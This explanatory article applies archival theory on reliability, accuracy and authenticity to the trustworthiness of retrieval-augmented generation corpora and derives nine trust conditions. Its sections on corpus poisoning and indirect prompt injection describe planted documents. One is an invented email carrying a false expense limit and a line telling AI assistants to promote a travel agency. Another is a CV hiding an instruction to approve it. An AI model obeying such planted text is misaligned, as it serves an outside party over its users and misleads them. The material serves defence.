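# What makes a retrieval corpus trustworthy enough to ground an AI system

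## How a retrieval corpus grounds an AI system and how it can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a collection of documents called the retrieval corpus. A search component fetches the passages that seem most relevant to a question, and the model writes its answer from them. The corpus may hold a company's policies, a hospital's guidelines or an encyclopedia. For an assistant that searches the internet, it is in effect the public web. Engineers call an answer "grounded" when it is based on fetched passages and not on the model's training alone.

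Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They noted that a language model cannot easily revise what it learned in training, and that a user cannot easily see where one of its statements comes from. A separate store of text helps with both problems, because its maintainers can replace a document without retraining the model, and a user can open the passage behind an answer. But the answer then depends on the quality of the documents in the store. If a retrieved passage is wrong, the model can repeat the error in fluent prose and cite the passage as its source.

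### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system's operator gathers documents and extracts their text. Software then cuts the text into passages short enough to compare with a question and to fit, several at a time, into the model's input. Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into 21 million separate 100-word passages.

An encoder, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each passage into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers that works like coordinates, so texts on similar subjects lie close together. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, used a small encoder that produces 384 numbers for each text. The software stores the vectors in an index, which lets it find nearby vectors quickly without comparing the question with every passage.

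A survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), describes this preparation as a short algorithm that stores only vectors and text. It has no fields for an author, a date or a status such as "withdrawn" unless operators add them. Cutting documents into passages makes this gap more serious, because a paragraph from page nine no longer carries the title and date from page one.

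At question time an encoder turns the question into a vector too. The retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best *k*, a number that the operator sets; Lewis and colleagues trained their system with 5 and with 10. The software places these passages beside the question in the model's input, and the model writes. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, put the two stages into formulas, which in slightly simplified notation are:

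*R*(*q*, *D*) = the *k* passages *d* in *D* with the highest *s*(*q*, *d*)

*y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*)

Here *q* is the question, *D* the corpus, *R* the retriever and *s* its score. *F* is the language model, *P* the developer's standing instructions for it, and *y* the answer.

The corpus enters the second formula only through *R*(*q*, *D*), so a document outside the top *k* has no influence on that answer, however false or malicious it is. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, treat retrieval as the boundary to measure, because outside text can affect the system only after it is retrieved. The retrieved passages do not fully determine the answer, though. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer,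 drawing on what the model had learned in training.

### What the score measures

In its common form the scoring rule fits on one line:

*s*(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*)

*E* is the encoder, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity, the other usual choice, does the same after scaling both vectors to length one. Developers often train encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them, adjusting the network until each pair scores high. A high score therefore means the passage resembles the kind of text that answers such questions.

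The rule uses only the wording of the question and the passage, not whether the passage is true, when it was written, or who wrote it. Older keyword methods such as BM25, which score passages by the words they share with the question and give rare words more weight, have the same limit.

The most obvious thing a similarity score leaves out is whether a statement is true. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" match a question about the port equally well, but at most one of them is right. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) reports that sentences contradicting an original scored 0.812 on average in similarity to it, while sentences restating it scored 0.800. A contradiction may change only one number, whereas a paraphrase changes many words. The sample is small, with 22 contradictions and 32 restatements, and Yadav develops a competing product,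 so the tiny difference in favour of contradictions deserves little weight. The overlap between the two groups matters more, because no similarity cut-off could separate restatements from contradictions with acceptable precision.

Standard vector search also ignores a text's age. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, observe that it assumes relevance depends only on semantic similarity and stays fixed once the encoder has processed a text. Chakraborty and Guha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph RAG*, illustrate the problem with a construction contract. The 2020 text requires Grade 25 concrete, a 2022 amendment replaces that with Grade 30, and a 2024 addendum requires Grade 40 for the station box. A question about the station box matches all three clauses, but only the addendum is binding.

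In that example the current text at least has an even chance, but current text can also rank far below the text it supersedes. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) presents a question about whether a software flaw is still open. The notice that the flaw had been repaired ranked 420th among 2,300 documents because it was written in terms of version numbers and releases, while the question was about vulnerabilities. The original warning ranked high, and the system answered that the flaw was unrepaired.

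Engineers can account for age separately from similarity by filtering passages by date, or by multiplying each similarity score by a weight that shrinks as the passage ages. In a worked example by Wei and colleagues, the weight halves every 30 units of time, and the most similar of ten passages, with a score of 0.970, drops to ninth place because it is 55 units old. Grofsky tested a similar correction on computer-security data. Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant item among the first ten. The correction raised that rate from 0 to 0.60 on a varied collection, but its settings needed tuning for each corpus. Weighting by age also pushes down old rules that are still in force.

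*TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which is widely used search software, does not track who owns a document or who had permission to write it. The system around the library has to do any such checks.

The rule captures relevance only approximately. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, built strings of visibly meaningless text by optimising only their similarity to a question. Across seven datasets and five retrievers, these strings frequently outscored the best genuine passage and often ranked first in the whole corpus. An honestly kept collection would not contain such strings, but they show that a high score is evidence that two vectors are close, which usually, but not always, means the passage is useful.

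### Who can add text to the corpus

If the score ignores origin, much depends on who can put text where the retriever will find it. Corpora differ widely in this respect.

In a closed, edited collection, named people decide what goes in. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the typical case, in which the operator knows the sources in advance and few people have write access. However, a fixed collection is not always an edited one. Lewis and colleagues used a fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, and almost anyone could have written in it before then.

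It may be easier to get text into a workplace store than its owners assume, because staff write to it every day and it often takes in material from elsewhere. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a study of an assistant for engineers who keep computer systems running, lists the entry points: a wiki with many editors, a repository of operating procedures, and software that automatically indexes support tickets and incident reports. An attacker who uses one of these needs no access to the machine that runs the model. Where the store also includes incoming mail, an outsider needs only an employee's address to add text to it, even if only staff can use the assistant.

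Nobody controls what enters the open web. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can comment on a forum or edit a wiki, and that systems which search the web fetch fresh pages for each question. An attacker's page must still compete with everything else a search engine might return, so even a highly relevant page may never reach the model. Getting a document into a company's store may be harder, but once it is there it competes with few others on its subject.

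### Four ways a document can mislead

**The document is false.** Its author made a mistake, guessed, or never meant it as fact. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. Zhang and colleagues trace the advice to an 11-year-old joke on the forum Reddit. The joke's original readers could tell from the setting that it wasn't serious, but the summary presented it as a cooking tip.

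**The document is out of date.** It was correct when it was written, but the facts or the rules have since changed. Sediqin (2026), in *GVD*, describes how organisations revise, replace and re-upload their policies until contradictory versions sit side by side in the repository. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) reports a test in which 70.3% of the prompts contained an obsolete value, usually next to the current one, when the store kept old and new values without marking which replaced which. The test deliberately revised 80% of its chains of facts, so the figure describes a fast-changing corpus and does not estimate the rate in an average one. Checking a page's date does not fully solve the problem, because a page published this week can describe a policy that has already expired (*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, 2026).

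**Someone planted the document to mislead.** Corpus poisoning means placing false or misleading documents in a corpus so that the system gives a wrong answer. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* for a slightly narrower aim, making a retriever return the attacker's passages for a wide range of questions. They distinguished it from the older practice of poisoning training data. In corpus poisoning the attacker changes only the collection, not the retriever or the model, so inspecting the model would not reveal the attack, and the fix is to find and remove the document. An attacker can also word the document to resemble the expected question so that it reaches the top *k*, whereas an honestly mistaken text gets there by chance.

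**The document contains instructions.** Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in a document so that a model that reads it follows them instead of its user's. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They described attackers placing instructions on a public page for a search to fetch, or sending them by email. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to judge CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. A language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from other text, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's question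 and the fetched passages as one sequence, from which it predicts what comes next.

The terms "corpus poisoning" and "prompt injection" overlap in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, since both depend on an attacker controlling a resource that the model consumes. Tran and colleagues separate them by the role of the planted text, which is misleading evidence in corpus poisoning and a command in prompt injection. One document can do both, but the distinction is useful because the possible damage differs. Misleading evidence spoils an answer, while a command can also trigger an action if the assistant is able to act, such as making an email assistant forward private messages.

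### An assistant for travel expenses

In this invented example, an employer's AI assistant answers staff questions about travel expenses. Its corpus consists of the finance department's folder, the staff wiki and a shared travel mailbox. An employee asks, "How much can I claim for a hotel per night?" The right answer is €180, and four documents in the corpus are relevant to the question.

The finance department's current policy, from 2026, sets the limit at €180. The department left its superseded 2023 policy in the folder, and that version has the same clause with a limit of €150. On the wiki, a colleague posted a plain-language summary that gives the limit as €210 because they mistakenly added the €30 meal allowance to the hotel rate. In the mailbox, an email from an outside sender claims that the limit has risen to €260 for bookings through a certain travel agency. The sender also included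 a line telling AI assistants to recommend that agency to anyone who asks about hotels. The false limit is an attempt at corpus poisoning, and the line to AI assistants is an attempt at indirect prompt injection.

The retriever compares the question with a passage from each document. The scores below are invented too, but they follow from the rule.

| Passage | Hotel limit | Condition | *s*(*q*, *d*) |
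|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's summary | €210 | false by mistake | 0.88 |
| Email from outside | €260 | planted, with an instruction | 0.86 |
| 2023 policy | €150 | out of date | 0.81 |
| 2026 policy | €180 | correct and in force | 0.80 |

The summary comes first because the colleague wrote it in the words that staff use, under the heading "How much can you claim for a hotel?" The email comes next because its sender anticipated the same question. Both policies use the phrase "reimbursable accommodation expenditure", which is less similar to the employee's wording. Their clauses differ in little more than one number, so their order is nearly random. If the operator has set *k* to 3, the model receives the summary, the email and the 2023 policy. It also receives the 2026 policy if *k* is 4, but then it has four different amounts.

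## What archival theory means by a trustworthy record

Someone choosing among the four hotel limits would want to know who issued each document, for what purpose, and whether anyone had changed it since. Archivists ask the same questions about the papers in their care, and archival theory covers how to answer them. Its subject is the record, a document that a person or organisation made or received in the course of practical activity and set aside for action or reference. The finance department's policy is a record, and so is the outside sender's email if staff received it at work and filed it. A record can therefore be false, so archivists need further tests before they trust one.

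### Custody, order and the links between records

The archivist Hilary Jenkinson made custody the main test in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). He counted a document as archival only if it had played a part in a public or private transaction and the people responsible for that transaction, or their legitimate successors, had then kept it for their own use.

Jenkinson argued that officials write records to get work done, so they have little reason to shape the text for posterity. They also rely on the records later, which gives them a motive to keep them correct. If responsible people then hold the records without interruption, an outsider has no chance to alter or replace them. Jenkinson concluded that under unbroken custody "the possibility of forgery is practically nil", as Kastenhofer quotes him in *The logic of archival authenticity* (2015). He allowed for exceptions where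 a break in custody had gone unnoticed, or where one body kept documents that another had made.

The argument is weakest on the officials' motives. An official who is not writing for historians may still write to please a superior or hide a mistake, and unbroken custody would preserve any falsehoods that result.

Custody is one part of a record's provenance, which covers who created it, in what activity, and what has happened to it since. To protect provenance, archivists keep all of one creator's records, called a fonds, together and in the order the creator gave them. Britain learned the value of original order after successive keepers of the papers of the Secretaries of State rearranged them without noting the old arrangement. This destroyed evidence of how the Secretaries had worked and which papers belonged together.

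The order rests on the archival bond, the link between a record and the others that belong to the same activity. Heather MacNeil writes in *Providing Grounds for Trust II* (2002) that every record has this bond, which arises when someone makes or receives the record and sets it aside. Offices often express it as a classification code or file number. In the travel-expenses example, a file number could tie the 2023 policy to the decision that replaced it. A reader could then see from the file that the policy had lapsed, which the clause about hotels doesn't show on its own.

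### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Good custody can show that a document is the one an office filed, but not that its contents are accurate. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, argued in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) that archivists must treat these as separate questions.

Reliability is a record's trustworthiness as a statement of fact. Anyone can treat a reliable certificate of citizenship as the fact that its holder is a citizen. For Duranti, reliability depends only on how complete the record's form is and how closely the procedure that produced it was controlled. A complete form usually includes a date, which relates the author to the content, and a signature, which makes a named person responsible. The procedure includes rules on who may sign what, who else must record the same fact, and where the document goes next.

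Two memos from a manager to an employee show how control affects a record's trustworthiness. The manager signs one and sends it through the records office. The manager emails the other directly to the employee, without copying the records office or requesting an acknowledgement. Both are originals, but in Duranti's view a reader can act on the signed memo and should verify the emailed one. A copy can also be more reliable than its original. In Roman towns, municipal officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and this controlled procedure gave the transcripts a standing the private documents lacked.

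A record is authentic if it is what it is presented as and has not been tampered with or corrupted. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable. An electronic seal, for example, can show that the text of an email is unchanged, but if the sender wrote it under no controls, the seal does not make it better evidence than it was when written.

Suppose a registrar enters the wrong date of birth on a birth certificate, signs it and files it, and nobody touches it again. The certificate is authentic because it is the document that the registrar issued. By Duranti's two factors it is also reliable, since a competent official completed the proper form in the proper way. Reliability is thus a good reason to believe a record, but it doesn't guarantee that the record is correct. Correctness needs its own term, and Duranti later supplied one, accuracy, in *The Reliability, Accuracy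 and Authenticity of Digital Records*, a set of slides that defines all three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | trustworthiness as a statement of fact | the author's competence and controls on the record's creation |
| Accuracy | correctness and precision of the content | the author's competence and controls on recording and transmitting the content |
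| Authenticity | being what it claims to be, without tampering or corruption | the record's identity and integrity |

A record can be reliable, accurate and authentic even if the rule it states is no longer in force. The 2023 travel policy may be all three as a record of what the finance department decided in 2023, and an archive would keep it for that reason.

Duranti warned in 1995 that offices were wrongly putting the authenticity of records ahead of their reliability. They were buying electronic seals and time stamps while letting almost anyone create records in almost any form. In her judgement, the resulting records might be authentic but were certainly not reliable, and such records are of no use to people who want to establish what happened.

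### What changed with digital records

In 1996 a Canadian commission of inquiry into the deployment of troops to Somalia asked for the logs of messages reaching National Defence headquarters. Duranti (2001), in *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*, recounts that the commission found empty entries and missing or duplicate serial numbers in the database. Investigators found no evidence of tampering but could not rule it out. The operations centre had no standard procedures for the log, no system audits and no effective security. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record, even though they had been in the department's own system.

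The InterPARES project (International Research on Permanent Authentic Records in Electronic Systems) began studying such problems in January 1999, with Duranti as director and MacNeil as chair of the authenticity task force. The task force divided authenticity into identity and integrity, which an archivist can check separately. Identity consists of the attributes that distinguish a record from others, including its author, addressee, dates, subject and archival bond. Integrity means that the record is complete and unaltered in its essentials.

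A digital record can change physically and keep its integrity if its essentials stay intact. MacNeil explains that the test is whether the message still serves its purpose. An authentic copy of an email may consist of the text, names and date in a different layout from the one its author saw. A map must keep its colours, because they carry part of the message.

Some physical change to a digital record is unavoidable. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust* (2000) cites the computer scientist David Levy's point that people decide whether a sheet of paper is really someone's will by examining the history of that sheet, which they can do because it has lasted. A digital record has no such lasting object. A computer stores it as digits, often in several components, and software must reassemble it each time someone reads it. InterPARES concluded that people can preserve only the ability to reproduce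 an electronic record, not the record itself.

Unbroken custody was no longer enough to make a record trustworthy, because the same office can hold a storage device for thirty years while a faulty conversion alters every document on it. InterPARES therefore widened custody into a chain of preservation, a system of controls that protects a record's identity and integrity through storage, retrieval and presentation. By this standard, the chain includes splitting a policy into passages and showing one to a language model, as well as guarding the server. According to InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria*, records are at greatest risk when they pass between people or systems, or when someone replaces the hardware or software. Designers can protect records very strongly within one system by logging every action and giving users only copies, so that the filed record never leaves its place, but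 those controls do not extend beyond that system.

#### Presumption and verification

Archivists cannot inspect every record, so they mostly infer authenticity from how an office kept its records, an inference they call a presumption. For paper, it was enough that the office relied on the record in its ordinary business. InterPARES asked for further evidence for digital records, because people can easily alter them, by accident or on purpose. Canadian law had moved in a similar direction. MacNeil describes an amendment to the rules of evidence that let a party prove the integrity of the system that stored a document instead of that of the document itself. She leaves open whether countries with civil-law traditions would accept the same principle.

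When the presumption is weak, archivists turn to verification, which means examining the records and looking for outside evidence about them. They can compare a record with a copy someone else preserved, a backup tape, or the office's register of incoming and outgoing documents. They can also study the text, the medium or the log of past changes, or get testimony from a trusted third party. Verification takes far more work per record, which is why the theory puts so much weight on keeping records well from the start.

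#### Authentication and the custodian

Authentication is a declaration, by someone with the authority to make it, that a record is authentic at a particular moment. It does not give the record lasting authenticity. A digital signature can support such a declaration by identifying the sender and showing that nobody altered the file in transit. Duranti likens it to a medieval seal. But software computes the signature from the file's exact bits, so the signature no longer matches once the file is converted to a new format, even if every word stays the same. Someone must then show by other means that the converted record is the same record.

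A declaration can also be wrong. Kastenhofer describes the *Privilegium Maius*, a set of charters that Duke Rudolf IV of Austria had forged in 1358–59 to raise his rank. It included texts in the names of Caesar and Nero. Petrarch examined the charters for the Emperor and pronounced them forgeries. In 1453 a later emperor, Friedrich III, acknowledged them anyway, and they became law. Friedrich was a Habsburg, like Rudolf, and the charters favoured their family.

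InterPARES tries to exclude that kind of interest through the idea of a trusted custodian, who must show that it has no reason to alter the records or let others alter them, and that it can carry out the necessary procedures. Duranti explains that while an office still needs its records for daily business, its own controls and its continuing reliance on them are sufficient. Neutrality becomes important once the office no longer needs them. A party with no stake in their content should then convert them to new technology, and a neutral body should certify the results.

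In practice, as MacNeil acknowledges, the creator and the preserver are often the same organisation, which makes it harder for the preserver to claim to have no stake. A custodian also cannot make up for careless authorship. InterPARES Trust, a later phase of the project, quotes a 2008 policy framework under which whoever makes the record is solely responsible for its reliability.

### The benchmark and baseline requirements

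The task force turned these ideas into eleven requirements for the preserver, the person or body responsible for keeping authentic records over the long term. Eight of them, the benchmark requirements A.1 to A.8, describe the evidence a preserver should seek about how the creator kept the records before handing them over.

| Requirement | What the creator should have done |
|---|---|
| A.1 Record attributes | stated the facts of each record's identity and integrity explicitly and linked them to it inseparably |
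| A.2 Access privileges | defined and enforced who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records |
| A.3 Loss and corruption | set up procedures to prevent, discover and correct both |
| A.4 Media and technology | protected records against decaying storage and changing technology |
| A.5 Documentary forms | fixed the form of the records that belong to each procedure |
| A.6 Authentication | where the law or the organisation requires it, laid down which records need authentication, by whom and how |
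| A.7 Authoritative record | where several copies exist, set procedures that identify the official one |
| A.8 Transfer of documentation | where records leave the live system, determined which documentation must go with them |

A.1 is the foundation for the rest. Its identity attributes include the names of the author, writer and addressee, the dates of creation and transmission, the matter, the archival bond and any attachments. Its integrity attributes include the office that handled the matter, the office responsible for the official copy, and the kinds of annotation and technical change the record has undergone. Much of this is obvious to the people who use a record every day, so they may never write it down. The preserver then has to collect large amounts of other material to recover a few basic facts.

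The facts must also be the right ones for that record. MacNeil gives the example of a message sent to a distribution list. If the office has since changed the list, the preserver needs the version that was current when the message went out, because today's version would name people who never received it.

A.2 requires more than a written policy. The task force tied access to competence, meaning both the authority and the capacity to carry out an action. It also expected an audit trail that logs what each officer did to each record. A.7 makes one office responsible for the official copies in each class of record, to reduce duplication and make someone accountable. Several copies can be authoritative if they serve different purposes. For hotel limits, an organisation would presumably make its finance department responsible, and a colleague's wiki summary would then have no official standing,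 however clear it was.

Three baseline requirements apply after the transfer, when the preserver makes and keeps the copies that people will use.

- **B.1** covers controls over transfer, maintenance and reproduction. Custody must be unbroken, the preserver must put security procedures into effect and monitor them, and the content must remain the same after copying.
- **B.2** covers documentation of each reproduction, with its date, the person responsible, the relation of the copy to the creator's record, and the effects on form, content, accessibility and use. If the preserver knows that a copy is not fully faithful, users must be able to find that out easily.
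- **B.3** covers the archival description, the account of the whole fonds that archivists write for users. It must set out the contexts in which the records arose and the changes they have undergone since.

The more benchmark requirements a creator has met, and the more fully, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. An office with strict access controls but poor backups still earns some confidence. The preserver, however, must meet all of the baseline requirements before it may attest that a copy is authentic.

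The difference arises because a preserver controls its own procedures but can only assess what the creator did, perhaps years earlier. It cannot go back and add a control the creator lacked. Each control that did exist is circumstantial evidence, and this evidence accumulates. If there is too little, verification can supply more. But the preserver will vouch for the result of its own procedures, so strength in one does not offset a gap in another. For example, if a preserver guards its servers well but keeps no account of a file conversion, a user who opens the new file cannot tell whether a table or footnote was lost.

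Even full compliance gives only what MacNeil describes as circumstantial probability, not certainty. The task force found counterparts for most of its requirements in three records-management standards, from the International Organization for Standardization, the US Department of Defense and the European Commission. That agreement shows that records professionals had reached similar views on good practice, but it does not measure how many false or altered records the practice keeps out.

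### Disputes among archivists

#### Systems without fixed records

InterPARES defined a record as having a fixed form and stable content, but its task force found that many digital systems hold nothing that meets this definition. The task force had drawn up a model of an ideal electronic record, broken down into its possible elements, and compared the model with working systems in four rounds of case studies. The researchers hoped to produce a typology listing the elements on which the authenticity of each type of record depends.

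Surprisingly many of the systems in the early rounds did not appear to contain records, mostly because their contents kept changing. MacNeil adds that in some cases the researchers had too little information to be sure. The typology failed because the researchers found no general connection between particular elements, such as a signature block or a registration number, and the authenticity of the documents that carried them.

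MacNeil attributes the failure partly to the search for features common to all records. Variation turned out to be normal in digital systems, as it was in the age of medieval manuscripts. The model also treated context too crudely. Several organisations pointed to their audit trails as proof of authenticity, but the researchers could not establish which actions those trails recorded. The eleven requirements survived because they mostly concern how an organisation runs its records system. Requirement A.5, for instance, leaves each creator to decide what form its documents need.

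For fluid systems, MacNeil proposed paying less attention to whether a record is unchangeable and more to whether the system can track changes. A wiki that keeps every saved version with its author and time would meet that test. Under Duranti's alternative, which she calls bounded variability, what appears on the screen may vary as long as fixed rules govern the variation, the same query always gives the same result, and nobody can overwrite the underlying data. An online catalogue can satisfy this definition, but a database that staff update every hour cannot, so the definition covers only part of what the task force had judged inadequate.

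#### Forgeries that pass the tests

Jenkinson's confidence about forgery looks misplaced given the cases Kastenhofer collects. Between 1986 and 1996, the con man John Drewe sold fakes painted by John Myatt. Buyers judge a painting largely by its history of ownership, so Drewe forged invoices and letters and slipped them into files at institutions such as the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum, where he had gained access through donations and false references. The papers looked right, and their place in a respected archive made them more convincing. The fraud ended when his former wife alerted the authorities.

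In another case, forged papers in the UK National Archives purported to show that the British government had Heinrich Himmler assassinated. A researcher's doubts led to a forensic examination, which found that the paper and typeface were wrong for the period. Archives were vulnerable to such insertions because they had concentrated on stopping people from removing documents. They also seldom describe every item, so an extra sheet in a file is easy to miss.

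A defender of Jenkinson can answer that outsiders had broken custody in both cases, which is one of the exceptions he allowed. This preserves his principle but makes it much less useful in practice, since the archives did not know that anyone had broken custody.

Forgeries by the legitimate issuing office are even harder to detect. Medieval clerics sometimes wrote and backdated charters for grants that a ruler had made only by word of mouth, or whose documents had burned. When the proper chancery wrote such a charter, its form was correct and nothing in it showed that it was forged. Some of these charters described the grant accurately and were false only about their date, which makes them the reverse of an authentic birth certificate with a false entry.

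The InterPARES approach works better than simply trusting custody because it assesses authenticity by degree and allows for outside checks. A letter inserted into a file may match the rest of the file perfectly but be missing from the register of incoming mail. Such checks don't help if the issuing office controls every source of comparison. Kastenhofer regards complete authenticity as an ideal that nobody can verify, and proposes labelling records by the extent to which archivists assume them to be authentic.

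#### Whether a custodian can be neutral

Other critics object to treating the record as a witness and the archivist as its impartial guardian. MacNeil sets out their case in *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (2001). She traces the archival idea of evidence to John Locke and to a belief that unbiased people, given the same evidence, will reach the same conclusion. Postmodern theorists argue that records help to construct the events they report, and that the rules for a trustworthy record favour whoever has the power to set them. A preference for written over oral records, for example, devalues the testimony of people whose history nobody wrote down. Records managers also see a signature as making someone responsible for the content, while the critics think it closes off questions about what the signer intended.

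Verne Harris made a related criticism from South Africa in *Claiming Less, Delivering More* (1997), calling the older archival thinking "sterile" and "outmoded". The struggle against apartheid and the building of democracy were changing the whole field of social memory there.

MacNeil accepts that reliability and authenticity are historical constructs, but she thinks archivists should keep standards for them and be ready to revise those standards. People want those who act in their name to account for what they did, and records are part of that account. Jenkinson's neutrality was narrower than the word suggests. He wanted archivists to preserve an office's records in the order the office kept them, whether or not they approved of the arrangement and however later readers might use the records, so an archivist serving a corrupt administration would preserve the evidence against it.

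This defence covers how an archive treats the records it already holds, but not how it chooses them. InterPARES tells preservers to select records partly for their "continuing value", and people with different interests will judge that value differently. A custodian with no reason to alter any record may still have left out records that contradict the ones in the archive, and none of the eleven requirements would reveal the omission.

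## Trust conditions for a retrieval corpus, derived from archival requirements

InterPARES wrote its requirements for people who preserve records over decades, but an operator who copies a finance policy into a search index faces several of the same problems. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the basic RAG method has no mechanism for tracking who wrote a document, controlling its versions, detecting tampering after ingestion, or logging which version informed an answer. Operators can add these mechanisms, but only as a separate layer around the retriever.

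Such a layer, and the people who run it, would have to meet the nine conditions below. The conditions were derived for this reference, and InterPARES has not endorsed them. Conditions 1 to 7 adapt InterPARES requirements, condition 8 is based on Duranti's distinction between authenticity and reliability, and condition 9 has no archival counterpart.

| | Trust condition | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
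| 1 | **Identity.** Every passage carries its author, date, subject and parent document. | A.1.a |
| 2 | **Owner and history.** A named person or office answers for each document, and a log records every change. | A.1.b |
| 3 | **Controlled writing.** Only people with authority over a subject can add or change documents about it. | A.2 |
| 4 | **Recovery.** Procedures find corrupted text and reverse the damage, also when someone rebuilds the index. | A.3, A.4 |
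| 5 | **One authoritative version.** The responsible office identifies the version in force and marks superseded ones. | A.7 |
| 6 | **Faithful reproduction.** Passages keep what matters in the document, and the operator documents how it made them and what they lack. | B.1, B.2 |
| 7 | **Retained context.** A reader can get from a passage to the activity and the related documents behind it. | B.3 |
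| 8 | **Reliable and accurate authorship.** A competent author wrote the document under suitable controls. | Duranti's definitions |
| 9 | **No authority to instruct.** The system uses fetched text as material for an answer and never obeys it. | none |

### How the requirements carry over

Condition 1 attaches identity to each passage, whereas InterPARES attached it to the record. MacNeil reports that offices in the project's case studies cared more about protecting the integrity of their records than about establishing their identity, and that many systems did not capture the archival bond at all. Staff can work that way because they know which folder they have open, but a language model receives the passage without the folder.

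For condition 2, Pacheco, Da Silva and De Freitas (2023) argue in *A metadata model for authenticity in digital archival descriptions* that an archive shows the integrity of a digital record by keeping a log of its changes, since digital documents change constantly. The record also needs an office responsible for it, because the log may show that someone changed €150 to €180 in March, but only that office can confirm whether the person was authorized to make the change.

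Condition 3 covers software as well as people, because a program that indexes a shared mailbox also writes to the corpus. A.2 bases write permission on competence, so a finance department could write about expenses but not fire safety, and an outside sender could write about neither.

Condition 4 matters most after an incident. According to MacNeil's commentary on A.3, an organisation should be able to rebuild its files from any backup by replaying every logged change since. An index needs the same precaution. If an operator deletes a planted document in May and restores an April backup in June, the document comes back unless the software also replays the deletion. Deleting the source file may also leave its passages and vectors in the index until the next rebuild.

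Condition 5 depends on someone with authority deciding which document overrides another, because that can't be determined from similarity. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a system that tracks versions explicitly and answered 90% of a set of version-related questions correctly, compared with 58% for plain RAG. Sometimes the overriding document is not a new version of the first. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* gives the example of a recall notice that overrides a drug's approval.

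Authority labels are less useful if nobody checks how the model applies them. In an experiment in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), the retriever found every applicable policy, and the model was given information about each document's authority and told to reject unsuitable documents. It could still choose the right action but cite a document that did not govern the case. A system with a separate step for deciding which documents applied did better, but it also used more computation, and the experiment cannot show which of several differences produced the gain.

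Requirements A.5, A.6 and A.8 carry over only loosely:

- **A.5** fixes the form of the records that belong to each procedure. A template with a compulsory start date would help an operator meet condition 1, but a corpus mixes documents from many procedures, and the InterPARES task force itself could not tie authenticity to particular elements of form.
- **A.6** concerns formal declarations that a record is authentic. Few organisations need these for the documents an assistant searches, and a signature on a whole file does not match a passage cut from it.
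- **A.8** covers the documentation that accompanies records when they leave a live system. In many corpora nothing leaves, because the wiki stays in use and the index only holds copies. If an organisation does move its documents to a new platform, conditions 1 and 7 cover most of what A.8 would demand.

A document could meet the first seven conditions and still be wrong. InterPARES had reason to leave this gap, since a preserver usually receives records long after their authors have finished with them. An employer that runs its own assistant can ask the author to correct the text, so condition 8 covers the author's competence and the controls on how the text is written, such as having a second person check the figures. *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) still lists reliability, accuracy and authenticity as separate characteristics of an authoritative record, and adds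 usability.

Condition 9 applies to the system that reads the corpus, and no corpus can meet it alone. A historian who reads a general's order in an archive does not carry it out, but a language model has no built-in separation between reading an order and following it. Removing every command from the corpus would not be practical, because legitimate documents contain them too ("send the completed form to payroll"). If a user wants the assistant to carry out that step, the authority comes from the user's request and extends no further. *Beyond the Document* (2026), which describes signed packages of documents for AI systems, treats signed credentials as useful building blocks but still lists prompt injection through retrieved evidence as a threat.

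The split between benchmark and baseline requirements suits an operator that takes in documents from elsewhere, because the operator can only estimate how well a supplier kept the documents but makes the passages itself. It therefore has little excuse for failing conditions 6 and 7. A company that indexes its own documents is better placed than an archive, since it can still add a missing date or appoint an owner for a document that lacks one.

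*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for people who operate a particle detector at CERN, and its design comes close to meeting several of these conditions. Only sources from the experiment's official tools may enter the corpus. Experts give each document a type, subject tags and a period of validity, and they retire superseded procedures or mark them obsolete. Each passage carries a document identifier, version and timestamp, which the operator sees with the answer, and an audit trail records changes to the corpus. The design depends on experts finding time to keep the validity periods current, and a proposal cannot show that they will.

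### Passages as reproductions

MacNeil distinguishes three kinds of copy. A copy in the form of the original is identical to it, an imitative copy reproduces the content and form but can be told apart from the original, and a simple copy reproduces only the content. A passage in a retrieval corpus is less than a simple copy because it holds only part of the content. By the InterPARES test, it can still be good enough if the message serves its purpose, but someone has to know what is missing. Software may reproduce a filed document in up to four steps before it reaches the model, through text recognition, cutting, summarising and embedding.

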